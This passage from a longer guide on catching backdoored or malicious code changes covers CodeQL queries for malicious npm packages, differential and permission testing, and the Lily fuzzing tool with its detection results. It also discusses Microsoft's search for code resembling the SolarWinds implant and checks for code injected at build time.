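*GENIE* (Gobbi and Kinder, 2024) turned known malicious npm packages into CodeQL queries. One package collected the user's name, the computer's name and the home directory, then sent them to a remote server. Packages that track their users can have a data-flow path of the same shape, and npm had no clear policy against tracking. The researchers therefore had to distinguish between kinds of data, so their query for this package required all three values to reach the request.

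Gobbi and Kinder's 12 queries found 125 previously unreported malicious packages without a false alarm, 91 of them through a single query. However, they exclude completely new kinds of malicious behaviour. A reviewer can settle a familiar case by its resemblance to known malware, but has to work out what a new path is for.

For the token program, the useful evidence is outside the path: who runs the receiving server, whether its documentation requires a token in the record, and whether anyone requested the change. A review system should retrieve this material along with the path. If it doesn't exist, the model should request an explanation or refer the change to a person. Comparing the change with the previous version may not help, because an attacker can reuse a flow the program already had.

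### Tests of intended behaviour

Ordinary computation can produce a wrong result without any flow to a sensitive sink. If a change makes an invoice total slightly too high, every value still goes where it did before. Finding the error requires knowing what the total should be, so the expected values should come from the specification, and preferably from someone other than the author of the change.

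Another check runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and gives the reviewer a list of the inputs for which the result changed. The reviewer compares this list with the stated purpose of the change. If a change described as a tidy-up alters any totals, it needs an explanation. The check finds new errors, but not errors that both versions share.

Testers can also check permissions by sending the same requests from different accounts and comparing the responses. The invoice flaw shows up when one account receives another's invoice. This method requires a running application and covers only the requests that somebody tries.

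Random tests are a poor way to find a hidden trigger. If a condition holds for a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests include one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance.

### Detecting backdoors at run time

Fuzzing improves on random testing by automatically varying inputs, keeping those that reach new code, and varying them further. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) uses fuzzing to look for backdoors in each new version of a program. Its tool, Lily, records which types of system call the program makes in each run. A system call is a request to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

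Let *P*(*x*) be the set of call types for an input *x*, and let *S* be the inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions. Lily flags an input if

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\notin\{P_{\text{new}}(s)\mid s\in S\}\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{new}}(x)\neq P_{\text{old}}(x)$$

The behaviour must be unusual for the new version and must not occur when the old version gets the same input. Lily then looks for changed lines that ran on that input and led to the unusual calls. For a compromised release of the file server vsFTPd, Lily's report highlighted seven lines, while the full diff between the releases was 1,407 lines.

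The researchers tested 13 programs, each with one backdoor. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks and ten were synthetic. The researchers fuzzed each change 20 times, for ten minutes each time.

| Share of runs | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor detected | 90% | 83% |
| False alarm on a harmless change | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| False alarm, using only the "unusual" condition | 14% | 20% |
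| False alarm, using only the "new" condition | 10% | 58% |

Two updates to the sound library libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. Lily flagged both in every run, so repeating a run would not have removed those alarms. The detection rates may not carry over to other attacks, since there are only 13 backdoors and the benchmark comes from the same research group.

Fuzzing can only find behaviour in code that it runs. Across 337 commits that changed code, coverage averaged about 32%, mostly because the projects' own fuzzing setups didn't reach the rest. Reviewers should closely read any changed line that no input has executed. They should read changes to the fuzzing setup just as closely, because the attackers who put a backdoor into the compression library XZ Utils in 2024 also disabled its fuzzing. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest running Lily as a service outside the project's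 control.

The saved inputs are another weak point. When they already included 100 inputs that triggered the backdoor, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards saved inputs that behave differently in the two versions, restored the detection rates but raised false alarms to about 2.5% and 18%. The researchers recommend using this mode periodically.

Lily needs a starting version without a backdoor, because it compares each version with the previous one. For code that may already contain a backdoor, its developers recommend an audit with their earlier tool, presented in *ROSA* (2025). That tool compares a short fuzzing session with a long one on the same version. It often takes several hours and produces several false alarms, which is acceptable for a single audit but not for every commit.

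Lily would probably miss the change in the token program, because the program already sends reports and adding a token to one introduces no new type of system call. It would also miss a wrong invoice total for the same reason. Taint tracking covers the token, but Lily can catch a backdoor that uses an operation missing from the tracer's lists.

### The search for code like the SolarWinds implant

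A query can search for a suspicious technique without running the code or specifying a source or a sink. In 2021 Microsoft used such queries to search its own code after the attack on SolarWinds, a company whose network-monitoring product had shipped with a hidden backdoor. Microsoft already stored CodeQL databases from its builds in one place, so it could run the same query across thousands of repositories.

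Some of the queries looked for names and literal values from the implant. They were quick to write and run, but they would miss a version with different names. Others looked for its techniques, such as hashing the names of running processes. These could match code that looked different, but they were harder to write and needed more computing power. Both kinds would miss an implant that used different names, literal values and techniques.

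Harmless code can also match both kinds of query, so Microsoft reviewed every finding. In its wider investigation, Microsoft found that the attackers had viewed some source code, but found no evidence that they had changed any. It described the queries as one part of "a mosaic of techniques", alongside checks of its build systems and finished programs.

### Code injected during a build

In the SolarWinds attack, malware on the build server added harmful source code while the product was compiling, as GitHub explains. The code was never in the repository, so a reviewer could have read every commit without finding it.

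For compiled languages, CodeQL creates its database by observing the build, so the database contains the injected code only if it is made on the infected server. GitHub advises teams to create the database on the server they suspect and to compare any flagged code with the original source. The database also includes a copy of the source used in the build. Comparing that whole copy with the repository would expose an added file even if no query matched it. GitHub warns that a negative result does not rule out a compromise.

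Two other checks don't depend on recognising the harmful code. Microsoft's compiler records hashes of the source files it compiles, and Microsoft compares them with the hashes of the original files. In a reproducible build, independent machines compile the same source and should produce identical programs, so a difference may mean that someone tampered with one of the builds. Neither check can detect harmful code that was already in the repository, so the source still needs review.
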